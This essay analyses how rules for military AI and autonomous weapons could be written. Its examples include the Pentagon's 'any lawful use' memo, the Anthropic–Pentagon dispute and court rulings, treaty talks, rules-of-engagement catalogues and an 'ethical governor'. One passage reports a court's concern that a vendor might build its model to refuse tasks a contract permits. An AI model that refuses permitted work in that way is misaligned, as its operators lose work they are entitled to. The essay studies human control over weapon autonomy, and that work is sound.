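Part of mission command does apply to AI weapons. Real orders combine an aim with firm limits, such as unit boundaries and no-fire areas, and software can check those limits. The human directing the machine can also work from an aim alone and decide each day how tightly to restrict the machine. Mission command is therefore a good argument for giving commanders general rules, but a poor argument for giving machines general permissions.

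### "Any lawful use" and two exceptions

The Pentagon adopted a very general rule at the start of 2026. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, told its procurement officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. It also told its components to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Treated as a catalogue, the rule has one entry, "whatever the law allows", with no list of functions, objects or conditions.

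One reason for general rules is speed. According to the memorandum, moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Kaplow's condition supports part of this reasoning. If a new model replaced the old one every month and the 200-hour entry had to be redone each time, three decisions a day would give each version of the entry only 90 uses, fewer than the 105 it needs. But adopting models this quickly leaves less time to find out what each one does badly, and a general permission does not make up for that.

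The other reason concerns authority. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. An officer who plans around a tool needs to know it will work for every lawful order. The argument applies to any catalogue whose entries someone outside the chain of command can change.

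This view led to a dispute with the American AI company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave, including how they fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. In a statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

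Both sides defended general rules that would apply in every place and on every mission. The Pentagon wanted "everything lawful", and Anthropic wanted "everything lawful except two things". Anthropic later described its exceptions as "high-level usage areas" unrelated to operational decisions. The two sides may not have disagreed much about what the machine should do. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. They disagreed about who may write a prohibition, and whether the Pentagon could later lift it alone.

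A dispute over how the military could depart from the restrictions made matters worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, stated that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to depart from one of the two restrictions. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael remembers the offer correctly, it is a bad way to handle doubtful cases, because a missile crew cannot call the company while the missile is in the air.

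The restrictions were also hard to enforce. According to the undisputed facts before the court, the usage policy for the military was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a model after delivery. A general prohibition in a contract therefore depends on the customer's staff knowing about and obeying it.

Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent a last proposal, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either exception. Negotiations failed, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems.

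OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The contract is looser, because it permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause adds no restriction where other rules don't already require human control.

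OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes to them cannot loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, compared this claim with the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law, and concluded that it appears to be wrong. If they are right, the Pentagon can widen what the contract permits by rewriting its own policy.

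OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. Its models run only in data centres and not on devices in the field, its own safety software stays switched on, and security-cleared staff monitor the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The restriction to data centres is a more definite limit than anything in the contract's clause on weapons, and an engineer can check it. It does not rule out every such weapon, since a drone with a working data link could in principle take its instructions from a data centre. Even so, the most effective part of this very general agreement seems to be a specific technical restriction.

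Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that the Pentagon's memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum's public text does not mention that requirement or Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which contains it. OpenAI's contract, which came seven weeks later, cites the directive as binding. The memorandum does order officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, so the worry is reasonable, but failing to mention the requirement does not repeal it. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, makes a better-supported objection in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*. She argues that any standard of "all lawful use" leaves room for violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians.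 Such a standard adds no protection where the law has gaps.

Two federal courts have since ruled on the designation, under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would build the model to refuse tasks the contract allows.

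Neither ruling settles whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a good rule, but the appeals ruling points to a weakness of any catalogue that exists only on paper. A commander who reads a contract permitting every lawful use may receive a model trained with prohibitions that the contract doesn't mention.

The case was still open in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials support the request, warning that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can earn them the designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To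 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

### Bans that hold everywhere

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons also want general rules, but because they don't trust armed forces to decide case by case. In a joint appeal of 12 November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Like the ICRC, the coalition wants to ban weapons that target people. It also wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control.

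Campaigners give several reasons for wanting the bans to apply everywhere. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from fighters because they miss subtle signs of a person's intentions. Biases in the software could lead to more harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Opaque systems would also make it hard to hold an operator or developer responsible. If these faults belong to the technology, a staff officer cannot remove them by choosing a better location or a shorter time window. A ban also protects against optimism among staff, who will tend to judge conditions good enough when they are under pressure to win.

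Kaplow's trade-off supports the campaigners more than the Pentagon. A treaty is extremely hard to write (the UN talks have lasted more than a decade), but it applies to an enormous number of decisions, covering every attack by every member state, so fixing its content in advance is worth the effort. "No machine may select a person as its target" and "any lawful use" both have the widest possible scope, but the first is still a fairly exact rule, while the second leaves almost all the content open.

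A firm ban would be too broad in some cases. It would forbid an autonomous gun that fires at soldiers in an otherwise empty minefield, even if tests showed that the gun made fewer mistakes than human sentries. Campaigners can accept this, partly because a weapon built for the minefield can end up in a town or with a criminal gang. The ban would also leave some cases unclear, because it depends on whether a weapon targets people or objects. A missile that homes in on a tank targets an object, though it kills the crew. So does a missile that homes in on a motorcycle, but nobody would build one except to hit the rider.

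The campaign's other proposed ban, on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, is a standard. A treaty would make it universal but not exact, because someone would still have to decide whether an operator who supervises forty drones meaningfully controls them.

### What consensus leaves in a text

General rules also have a practical attraction: many parties can sign them. NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, and it applies them to autonomous systems that contain AI:

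- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways
- bias mitigation

None of NATO's six principles permits or forbids a particular decision. "Reliability" sets no error rate, and could hardly set one that suited both a translation program and a torpedo. NATO's Data and AI Review Board is partly responsible for putting the principles into practice. The principles give allies a common vocabulary and a set of questions for manufacturers, but they are too general for a drone to act on.

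At the UN, states negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on "elements for an instrument", a possible basis for new rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report, says the American and Russian delegations secured several cuts in the final stage: a requirement that a human verify a target selected by AI before the strike, the words "predictably" and "reliably" as requirements for the systems, and a provision on ethical considerations.

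This account is second-hand, but one would expect such cuts from negotiators who need everyone's agreement. Suppose 120 states each have a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given clause, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept it is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent. The probability that they all accept three such clauses is under 3 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, since real states bargain, trade concessions and vote in blocs, but they show why deletion is the easiest way to reach agreement when a single delegation can block the text.

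The reported cuts removed vague wording as well as detail. One was "reliably", a vague word, though NATO's members, including the United States, accept "reliability" as a principle. The United States may have found the same idea less acceptable in a text that could become binding. Another was human verification, which was close to a rule because an investigator can establish whether anybody looked at the target. The need for consensus appears to remove whatever might constrain a state that has or wants the weapon, whether the wording is exact or vague.

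The same convention produced an exact ban in 1995, when its members prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Hardly any army depended on such lasers at the time. States agreed on the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the convention, where no opponent could block them, and the United States and Russia have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. When a ban applies everywhere, a government can adapt to a new threat only by leaving the treaty.

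In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A month later, the convention's members met in Geneva for their five-yearly review conference. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones (2026).

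The conference gave the expert group another two years. The group will continue to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and is due to recommend its legal form in 2028, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement remained open. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Until 2028 at the earliest, nobody writing a catalogue can rely on this process for a binding list of prohibited decisions.

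Agreement is easier among fewer parties. If each state again has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a clause, the chance that Germany, France and Spain all accept it is 97 per cent. A common catalogue for Europe's planned combat network could therefore contain much more detail than a UN text, provided that the three states don't invite every potential buyer of the drones to join the negotiations.

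### When the drone has to decide

Critics of general rules object that such rules settle nothing at the moment of use. For example, a drone might find a four-axle vehicle under a tarpaulin near the motorway building site. "Any lawful use" allows an attack if the vehicle is a military objective, but nobody knows whether it is. NATO's principle of reliability does not set a required confidence level, so it is unclear whether 95 per cent is enough. A ban on targeting people does not apply, since the target is a vehicle. The law's rule of doubt explicitly protects people, but the software still needs a number at which doubt begins. Under all these texts, whether the drone fires depends on a threshold chosen by an engineer.

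Defenders can reply that general rules guide earlier decisions, such as which weapons to develop, which contracts to sign and whom to hold responsible. If a treaty keeps a weapon out of the arsenal, nobody has to decide whether to use it at the building site. Defenders can add that standards become more specific as people apply them. Over many decades of accident cases, courts worked out what "reasonable care" requires of a driver, and military lawyers could do the same for "feasible precautions" by reviewing one attack after another.

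The comparison with the courts is weak, above all because learning from court cases requires accidents to happen first. Drivers and insurers can also learn from published judgments, while armies classify most of what they know about their attacks. The law of negligence developed slowly, around human drivers whose abilities hardly changed. Military software may change several times a year, and a lesson about one version may not apply to the next.

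The argument about timing is sound, but it supports some general rules more than others. The drone's designers can apply a ban on machines that choose people as targets long before take-off, and the result is the same over the building site. Under "any lawful use", they still have to set a confidence threshold, a list of vehicle types and a procedure for uncertain cases, because the software cannot run without them. So a specific catalogue exists even under the most general rule, but the commander who launches the drone may never see it if nobody asks for it in writing.

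## The case for a general catalogue from which each mission draws

Armed forces already combine general and specific rules for their own soldiers. They keep a standing list of options for the use of force, and the staff of each operation select the ones they need, fill in the details and tighten them. A catalogue of machine decisions could work the same way, with a general part that covers all systems and that planners narrow for each mission. The mission's version would state the confidence threshold, which an engineer would otherwise choose out of sight, and the commander would read it before launching the drone.

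### From the compendium to a soldier's card

NATO's list of options for rules of engagement (ROE) is in a Military Committee document, MC 362/1, which only members and partner countries may read. This secrecy hinders even training. Officers arrive at multinational courses knowing nothing about ROE, or knowing rules that they may not discuss with the other students. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) therefore provides a public list that any country can use. Its four drafters came from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, and they spent three years writing it and testing it in workshops and courses. The US Naval War College has since published a similar guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

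The Sanremo compendium, which its drafters call a "menu", has 55 numbered series in 14 groups, ranging from individual self-defence (series 10) to the destruction of satellites (series 141). Many of the options are inconsistent with one another, because countries differ in law and policy and each approves the rules for its own forces. The compendium has a series for computer network operations but none for autonomous weapons. One could easily be added, since nearly every group has spare numbers and everything from 150 upwards is free.

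Series 31, on the identification of targets, shows how a rule gets from the compendium to a soldier. The wording and operation here are illustrative.

1. The compendium offers option A, "Attack only targets that you have identified by sight", and option B, "Attack only targets that you have identified by sight or by at least two of the following means: [specify]".
2. The planners of an operation choose B because the brigade will fight at night. They enter thermal imaging, radar and intercepted radio traffic, and send their choice up the chain of command as a request.
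3. The approving authority agrees but excludes radio traffic within five kilometres of any town, where civilians use similar radios. The commander passes the authorised rule on to the units.
4. A table shows which country's troops apply which options. One contingent's government insists on A, so its soldiers may fire only at what they can see.
5. Soldiers in the other contingents get a card: "Fire only at targets that you have identified by sight or that your commander has confirmed."

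The card leaves out the list of sensors. A rifleman has no radar, and nobody under fire can work through a page of conditions.

The general part of such a system can last a long time. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, the American standing rules of engagement of June 2005 were still current fifteen years later. In that time US forces fought several very different campaigns, and the rules for each operation covered the differences. The American rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a supplementary measure restricts it, a default few people would want for a drone.

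### The same steps for vehicle recognition

A general catalogue could contain an entry with blanks for the software that marks vehicles on the operator's map:

"The software may mark a vehicle of type [types] as hostile inside [area] from [start] to [end] if its confidence is at least [threshold] and [number] other sensors confirm the type. It passes everything else to the operator without a label."

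The catalogue would also limit what planners may enter. For example, they could choose only vehicle types the software has been tested on, a threshold of at least 95 per cent and a duration of at most 24 hours. For 14 May, the planners enter the SA-22, area C, 04:00 to 10:00, a threshold of 95 per cent and one other sensor, a radar receiver. Their headquarters excludes the motorway building site from area C because of the construction trucks there. The operator gets a card: "Until 10:00 the software marks only SA-22s whose radar is on. Look for the others yourself."

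Planners only had to fill in six blanks, and the result is almost the same as a narrow entry written from scratch. The card has a different purpose from the soldier's. It tells the operator what the software will miss, and doesn't need to summarise the compendium for the software, which can store all of it.

A layered catalogue takes more staff time at the start and less for each mission. Suppose staff need 200 hours to write the general entry with its limits and half an hour per mission to fill in the blanks, while a narrow entry written from scratch takes four hours. After n missions, the layered version has taken 200 + 0.5n hours and the separate entries 4n. The layered version takes less time in total from the 58th mission onwards, which a system that flies daily reaches in about two months.

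Dividing the work between testers and planners probably matters more than the hours saved, because a general catalogue on its own leaves out what planners know about this week's traffic, and one that the staff write overnight may leave out what testers know about the software.

Copying the system from soldiers to machines does carry a risk. When a commander restricts a soldier's permission to a smaller area or a shorter time, the soldier can do less harm and is no worse at recognising targets, but restricting software to one set of conditions can leave it with those it handles worst. Suppose testers ran nine tenths of their trials in summer, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and one tenth in snow, with an error rate of 9.1 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, and a ministry that looks only at the average approves the software for all seasons. A planner who then narrows the permission to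 "mountain pass, January" gets a machine that is wrong in about one in eleven cases. To prevent this, the general catalogue would have to state the test results for each condition separately.

### A standard, a list of exemptions and a waiver

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, offers a second model. It applies a general standard to every weapon and uses a list to determine which ones senior officials must examine. Under the 2023 wording, engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

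A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The appropriate level of human judgement may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between the functions of a single weapon. People can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

In addition to the usual legal review, three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and a further under secretary, who is responsible for research at the earlier stage and for acquisition at the later one. Four categories do not need this senior review:

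- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that select and engage objects under an operator's supervision, to defend an installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons that do the same to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
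- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Like entries in a catalogue, these categories combine a function with a kind of target and often a purpose. A Patriot battery that defends a base in auto-fire mode, with an operator watching, would fit the list. A drone that searches a valley for SA-22s and attacks them by itself would not, because it isn't defending anything nearby. The directive does not cover the software that marks vehicles on a map, because it isn't a weapon.

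The directive also allows limits to vary by mission. Tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. The Pentagon has thus set the same kinds of limit for every weapon, while the commander sets the period and area for each mission.

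The directive is less restrictive than it looks. Its list determines who must review a weapon, and senior officials can still approve a weapon that is not on it. They could approve even a machine that selects people as targets if they considered the level of human judgement appropriate. The boundaries of the categories are also vague. If an operator selects "the armoured column on the northern road" as a group of targets, a missile that then picks one of the vehicles still counts as semi-autonomous. The more vehicles an operator may treat as one group, the more autonomy a weapon can have without senior review.

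In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, though not the general standard. Some wartime needs cannot wait for several signatures, so it is sensible to allow waivers. But officials will be most tempted to use them for new weapons that troops at the front want quickly, which are the weapons officials know least about. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every waiver. It has also ordered an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that US forces have approved and deployed.

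The directive's 2023 wording was still in force in May 2026, four months after the Pentagon's memorandum on AI. If the Pentagon changes the directive, it has 30 days to tell the defence committees in Congress and explain why.

### What the German ministry fixes for every system

Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) brought *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a general concept on military AI (K-9000/102), into force on 9 April 2026. It covers everything from office software to weapons, and its public version largely follows a classified one. The concept only partly answers the FCAS forum's question, because it mostly specifies what people must decide and leaves the decisions to them.

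| Matter | Fixed for all systems | Left to each project or mission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team must record it as early as possible | What the purpose is |
| Risks | Five categories to consider over the system's whole life | Which risks matter and what to do about them |
| Tests | Separate data for training and testing; assessors from outside the development team | The test data and the tolerable error rate |
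| Human control | Trained users, a chain of command, a weapons review | Goal, target types, duration, area, and how far a person intervenes |

The ministry introduced the duty to record a purpose so that project teams could establish early on whether their system is exempt from the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Recording "for military use" could be enough to establish this without specifying what the software may decide, so the duty may not require a catalogue for each use. The exemption also depends on what a system is used for, not on who uses it. If the Bundeswehr sent its reconnaissance drones to look for stranded cars after a flood, the Act would probably apply to the recognition software on board.

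The concept does not sort military systems into risk classes. The AI Act has such classes, from prohibited to minimal risk, but they bind the ministry only where the exemption does not apply. An annex to the concept groups possible risks under data, models, operation, users and regulation. For vehicle recognition, these could include:

- training images that an enemy has manipulated (data)
- a classifier that gets worse as the enemy changes its camouflage (models)
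- a network failure (operation)
- an operator who trusts every label (users)
- a dispute over who is responsible for the software (regulation)

BMVg does not claim that its list is complete, since the risks depend heavily on the individual system, and it leaves the procedure to a later regulation. It treats bans as a last resort. It also requires teams to weigh the risks of not using AI, such as inferiority to an enemy that uses it.

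One of the strictest requirements is that high-risk systems pass a "zero-failure" test, but without risk classes in the public version, it is unclear which weapons count as high-risk. The public version also sets no number of trials. A system could pass after 30 trials without an error, which would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 10 per cent, or after 3,000, which would support a rate below 0.1 per cent.

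The concept is more concrete on human control. The ministry distinguishes control from interaction, which means a person taking part in selecting and attacking targets. Interaction should happen whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. People can also exercise control beforehand. Germany and France agree that people must set a precise framework for an autonomous weapon's mission, including its goal, target types, duration and area.

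Those four items are the blanks in a layered catalogue, and they largely match the categories in which the Red Cross wants limits. But the German list does not mention the scale of an attack, so a frame could satisfy the list without specifying how many vehicles a drone may destroy in its two hours over the valley.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon that the ministry agreed with the foreign ministry is too narrow to make a good general rule. Such a weapon must be intended mainly to use lethal force against people alone, and it must perceive, decide, act and learn without any human influence. This excludes a drone that hunts SA-22s, because its target is a vehicle, and a gun that fires at soldiers but cannot learn. A ban based on this definition would leave almost every weapon governed only by the frame that people set for each mission.

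In a note on risk management, BMVg also recommends using AI in the spirit of mission command rather than by detailed orders. People would let a system start work, then decide from its first results how to continue. This suits software that searches images, because an analyst can check the first twenty labels and adjust the threshold, but it suits a missile less well because the first result may be an explosion.

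K-9000/102 therefore has a general layer with blanks to fill in for each mission, but no middle layer that limits what people may enter. Nothing in the public text stops a planner from entering "all vehicles" as the target type or a week as the duration, if the weapons review and the chain of command allow it. The American list of exemptions comes closer to a middle layer, because it treats defending a base differently from hunting for targets.

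### Do autonomous weapons need rules of engagement of their own?

A compendium written for soldiers relies on them to use their own judgment. Marcin Marcinko, a lawyer at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, makes this point in an abstract for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023). Rules of engagement are categorical in form, but commanders and soldiers often use knowledge, experience and intuition to decide how to react to a threat. Suppose a car rolls past the line at which the rules permit a warning shot. The soldier at the checkpoint sees that the driver is elderly and is looking for the brake, and waits. The rule can be short because the soldier can judge cases like this one. Even if engineers can put such a rule into code, the code will contain only the rule and not the soldier's judgment.

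Marcinko asks, but does not answer, whether fully autonomous weapons would need rules of engagement separate from those of the soldiers they serve with, and if so, whether the weapons could cope with them. He follows a French definition of "fully" autonomous, under which a weapon could change its own rules for engaging targets beyond the framework that humans had set. Separate rules of engagement would be of little use for such a weapon, because it could change those too. The question is more practical for weapons that cannot rewrite their instructions.

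In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argue that armed forces should add AI to their existing rules of engagement (ROE). One of their examples is a rule that software may flag targets but a human must confirm each one before a lethal attack. Another rule could allow a system to act without a human when a swarm of drones or a large number of missiles attacks a ship or base, but a commander would need authorisation from a higher level to use it. ROE could also confine a weapon to a geographic area or require it to check in with a human after a certain time.

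They are less convinced that accountability needs new rules. Military authority already passes from the political level down to the operator by strict procedures, which also govern who may release a weapon. They think a special provision on AI might be a useful clarification, but that the structure that prevents a gap in accountability is already in place. This structure establishes who gave permission, but it doesn't address Devitt's worry about commanders who sign without the facts.

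One difficulty with adding everything to the ROE is that forces do not use them to assign missions or give tactical instructions, as Cole and colleagues explain. A confidence threshold or a list of sensors that must agree is at least close to a tactical instruction. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest putting such details in the standard operating procedures that several armies already use to regulate their drones. These could prescribe checks before the mission, the permitted operating range and the steps for overriding the machine. For vehicle recognition, the ROE would then state whether software may mark targets at all and who must confirm them, and the operating procedure would contain the 95 per cent threshold.

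The best argument for separate rules concerns self-defence. Cole and colleagues describe it as a right that applies in all situations, including armed conflict, although countries define it differently. Rules for soldiers have to accept that someone who waits too long may die. An empty robot can wait. At the checkpoint it could hold fire until the car hits the barrier, and if the car turns out to be a bomb, the army has lost a machine. If the same rule applied to both, the robot would have a soldier's permission to shoot early without the soldier's reason for needing it. (The argument does not hold for a robot that guards a barracks full of people.)

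Germany and France seem to expect some separate rules for machines. In their joint position, one condition of human control is that people can set and "validate" the rules for the use of an autonomous weapon. Nobody validates a soldier's rules card in this sense, but testers have to check that a machine does what the rule requires, so the rule needs a version precise enough to test. Soldiers and machines can probably share the rules on what force the government wants to permit, as long as the machine also has its own operating limits and stricter rules on self-defence.

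### When layers conflict and selection becomes a habit

Layers of rules can contradict one another, and even a single document can contradict itself. K-9000/102 describes AI as a tool that supports decisions, not an autonomous decision-maker, but soon afterwards accepts that some uses of weapons need no human interaction. The two passages are compatible if the human who sets the frame for the mission counts as the decision-maker. But a project team that wants more autonomy and a lawyer who wants less can each cite the passage that supports their position.

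The simplest way to deal with conflicts is to let the machine do only what the general catalogue, headquarters and the mission's planners all permit. A conflict between them can then stop the machine from acting, but it can't give the machine unexpected permissions.

The restrictive method reduces flexibility, above all in a coalition. If three air forces each exclude a different tenth of the situations they expect, their common rule excludes 30 per cent. The method also does not resolve conflicts between orders and the catalogue. A drone ordered to protect a convoy may be able to do so only by firing at a vehicle type that the planners left out. Under the restrictive method it holds its fire, leaving the convoy unprotected.

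Cole and colleagues advise coalition members to negotiate over such differences rather than settle for the lowest common denominator, and to tell one another about any that remain. They don't consider agreement on every rule essential. To apply this advice in the European combat cloud, each label that passes between countries could carry the number of the entry under which the software attached it and the values filled into that entry's blanks. A French drone could then ignore a German label that rests on one sensor if French rules require two. The countries would have to number the entries the same way, but each could still decide what to permit.

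The alternative is for one country to lead. *Rules of Engagement*, a drafting guide for multinational task forces, has the lead nation issue the rules after consulting the others. Germany and France's joint fighter jet project has just failed, partly because of a quarrel over leadership, so countries may find it easier to agree on a numbering scheme than on a leader.

Selection can also become a habit. Staff who fill in the same six blanks every evening will be tempted to copy yesterday's values, which may do no harm for weeks. But if roadworks then brought construction trucks into area C, the share of correct labels would fall from 95 to 16 per cent, using the traffic figures from the earlier comparison of the front line and the building site, even though the software and the entry had not changed. BMVg lists a related user risk, that people get used to accepting whatever the AI suggests.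 This danger would grow if software also proposed the values for the blanks.

More signatures would not help much, because people can sign out of habit too. A blank that nobody can fill by copying would probably help more, such as one for the number of lorries that reconnaissance has counted in the area since the previous evening.

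## Whether rules can be written so that a machine can apply them

Software must be able to carry out the last layer of a catalogue, however many layers it has. A planner can enter "SA-22 in firing position" in a blank, but the machine can use the entry only if engineers have turned it into conditions a computer can check. In October 2022 the FCAS Forum asked whether an AI must understand a rule or whether it is enough that its behaviour conforms to it.

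A machine can follow a rule without understanding it. In a lift, a sensor measures the load, and the motor does not start if the load is above the limit. A drone can follow the rule "stay inside area C" in much the same way. Testers can check whether it does without examining its software, by sending it towards the boundary a few hundred times, but there is no agreed test for whether software understands a rule.

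Understanding matters in cases that a rule's writers did not foresee, such as a troop carrier now used as an ambulance. A soldier who sees stretchers going in will hold fire, but software that only conforms to the rule will attack unless its writers thought of stretchers. Conformity is therefore enough for rules whose writers can specify everything relevant in advance. Engineers and lawyers have been trying for years to find out which rules those are.

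### The ethical governor

An early attempt came from a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a prototype that they named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. Theirs is a separate piece of software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It cannot start an attack. It works in six steps:

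1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a vehicle.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, for example "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area in which the mission allows attacks).
3. It retrieves the rules in force. Rules from the law of war sit in a long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. The mission's ROE sit in a short-term memory.
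4. It checks the prohibitions. If the action breaks any of them, the governor blocks it and reports which one.
5. It checks the obligations. If none of them calls for an attack, the governor also blocks the action.
6. It searches for the weapon and release position that would disable the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option does more harm than the target's importance justifies, the robot does not fire.

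In symbols, the governor permits an attack a only if

λ ≥ τ ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ H(a) ≤ Hmax(N)

Here λ is the software's certainty about the target and τ is the threshold for the mission. The Fs are prohibitions, all of which must be false, and the Os are obligations, at least one of which must be true. H(a) is the expected civilian harm, and Hmax(N) is the most harm that planners accept for a target of importance N.

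This is a layered catalogue in code, in which the default is "forbidden". The word "obligation" is a little odd, since rules of engagement usually permit attacks without requiring them. In practice, each obligation serves as a catalogue entry, because the robot may fire only at targets that an obligation describes.

The narrow entry for 14 May can serve as a test if "attack" replaces "mark as hostile". The entry then prohibits an attack if the target is outside area C (F₁) or the time is outside 04:00 to 10:00 (F₂). The law also prohibits an attack if a medical facility or vehicle is within the weapon's damage radius (F₃). The only obligation (O₁) is to attack an SA-22 in firing position if a matching radar signal comes from the same spot. The threshold is 95 per cent.

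| What is there at 05:10 | Certainty "SA-22" | Prohibition broken | Obligation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-22 in firing position, radar on | 97% | None | O₁ | Harm check, then attack |
| Construction truck, no radar signal | 96% | None | None | No attack |
| SA-22, radar on, 200 metres outside area C | 98% | F₁ | O₁ | No attack |
| SA-22, radar on, beside an ambulance that the sensors miss | 97% | None found | O₁ | Harm check, then attack |

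Only the obligation protects the driver of the construction truck. A governor with only prohibitions would have permitted the launch, because the software's confidence in its wrong label is high enough and no rule mentions trucks. In the last row, the patients die even though the logic is correct, because a rule about ambulances applies only to ambulances that the sensors have detected.

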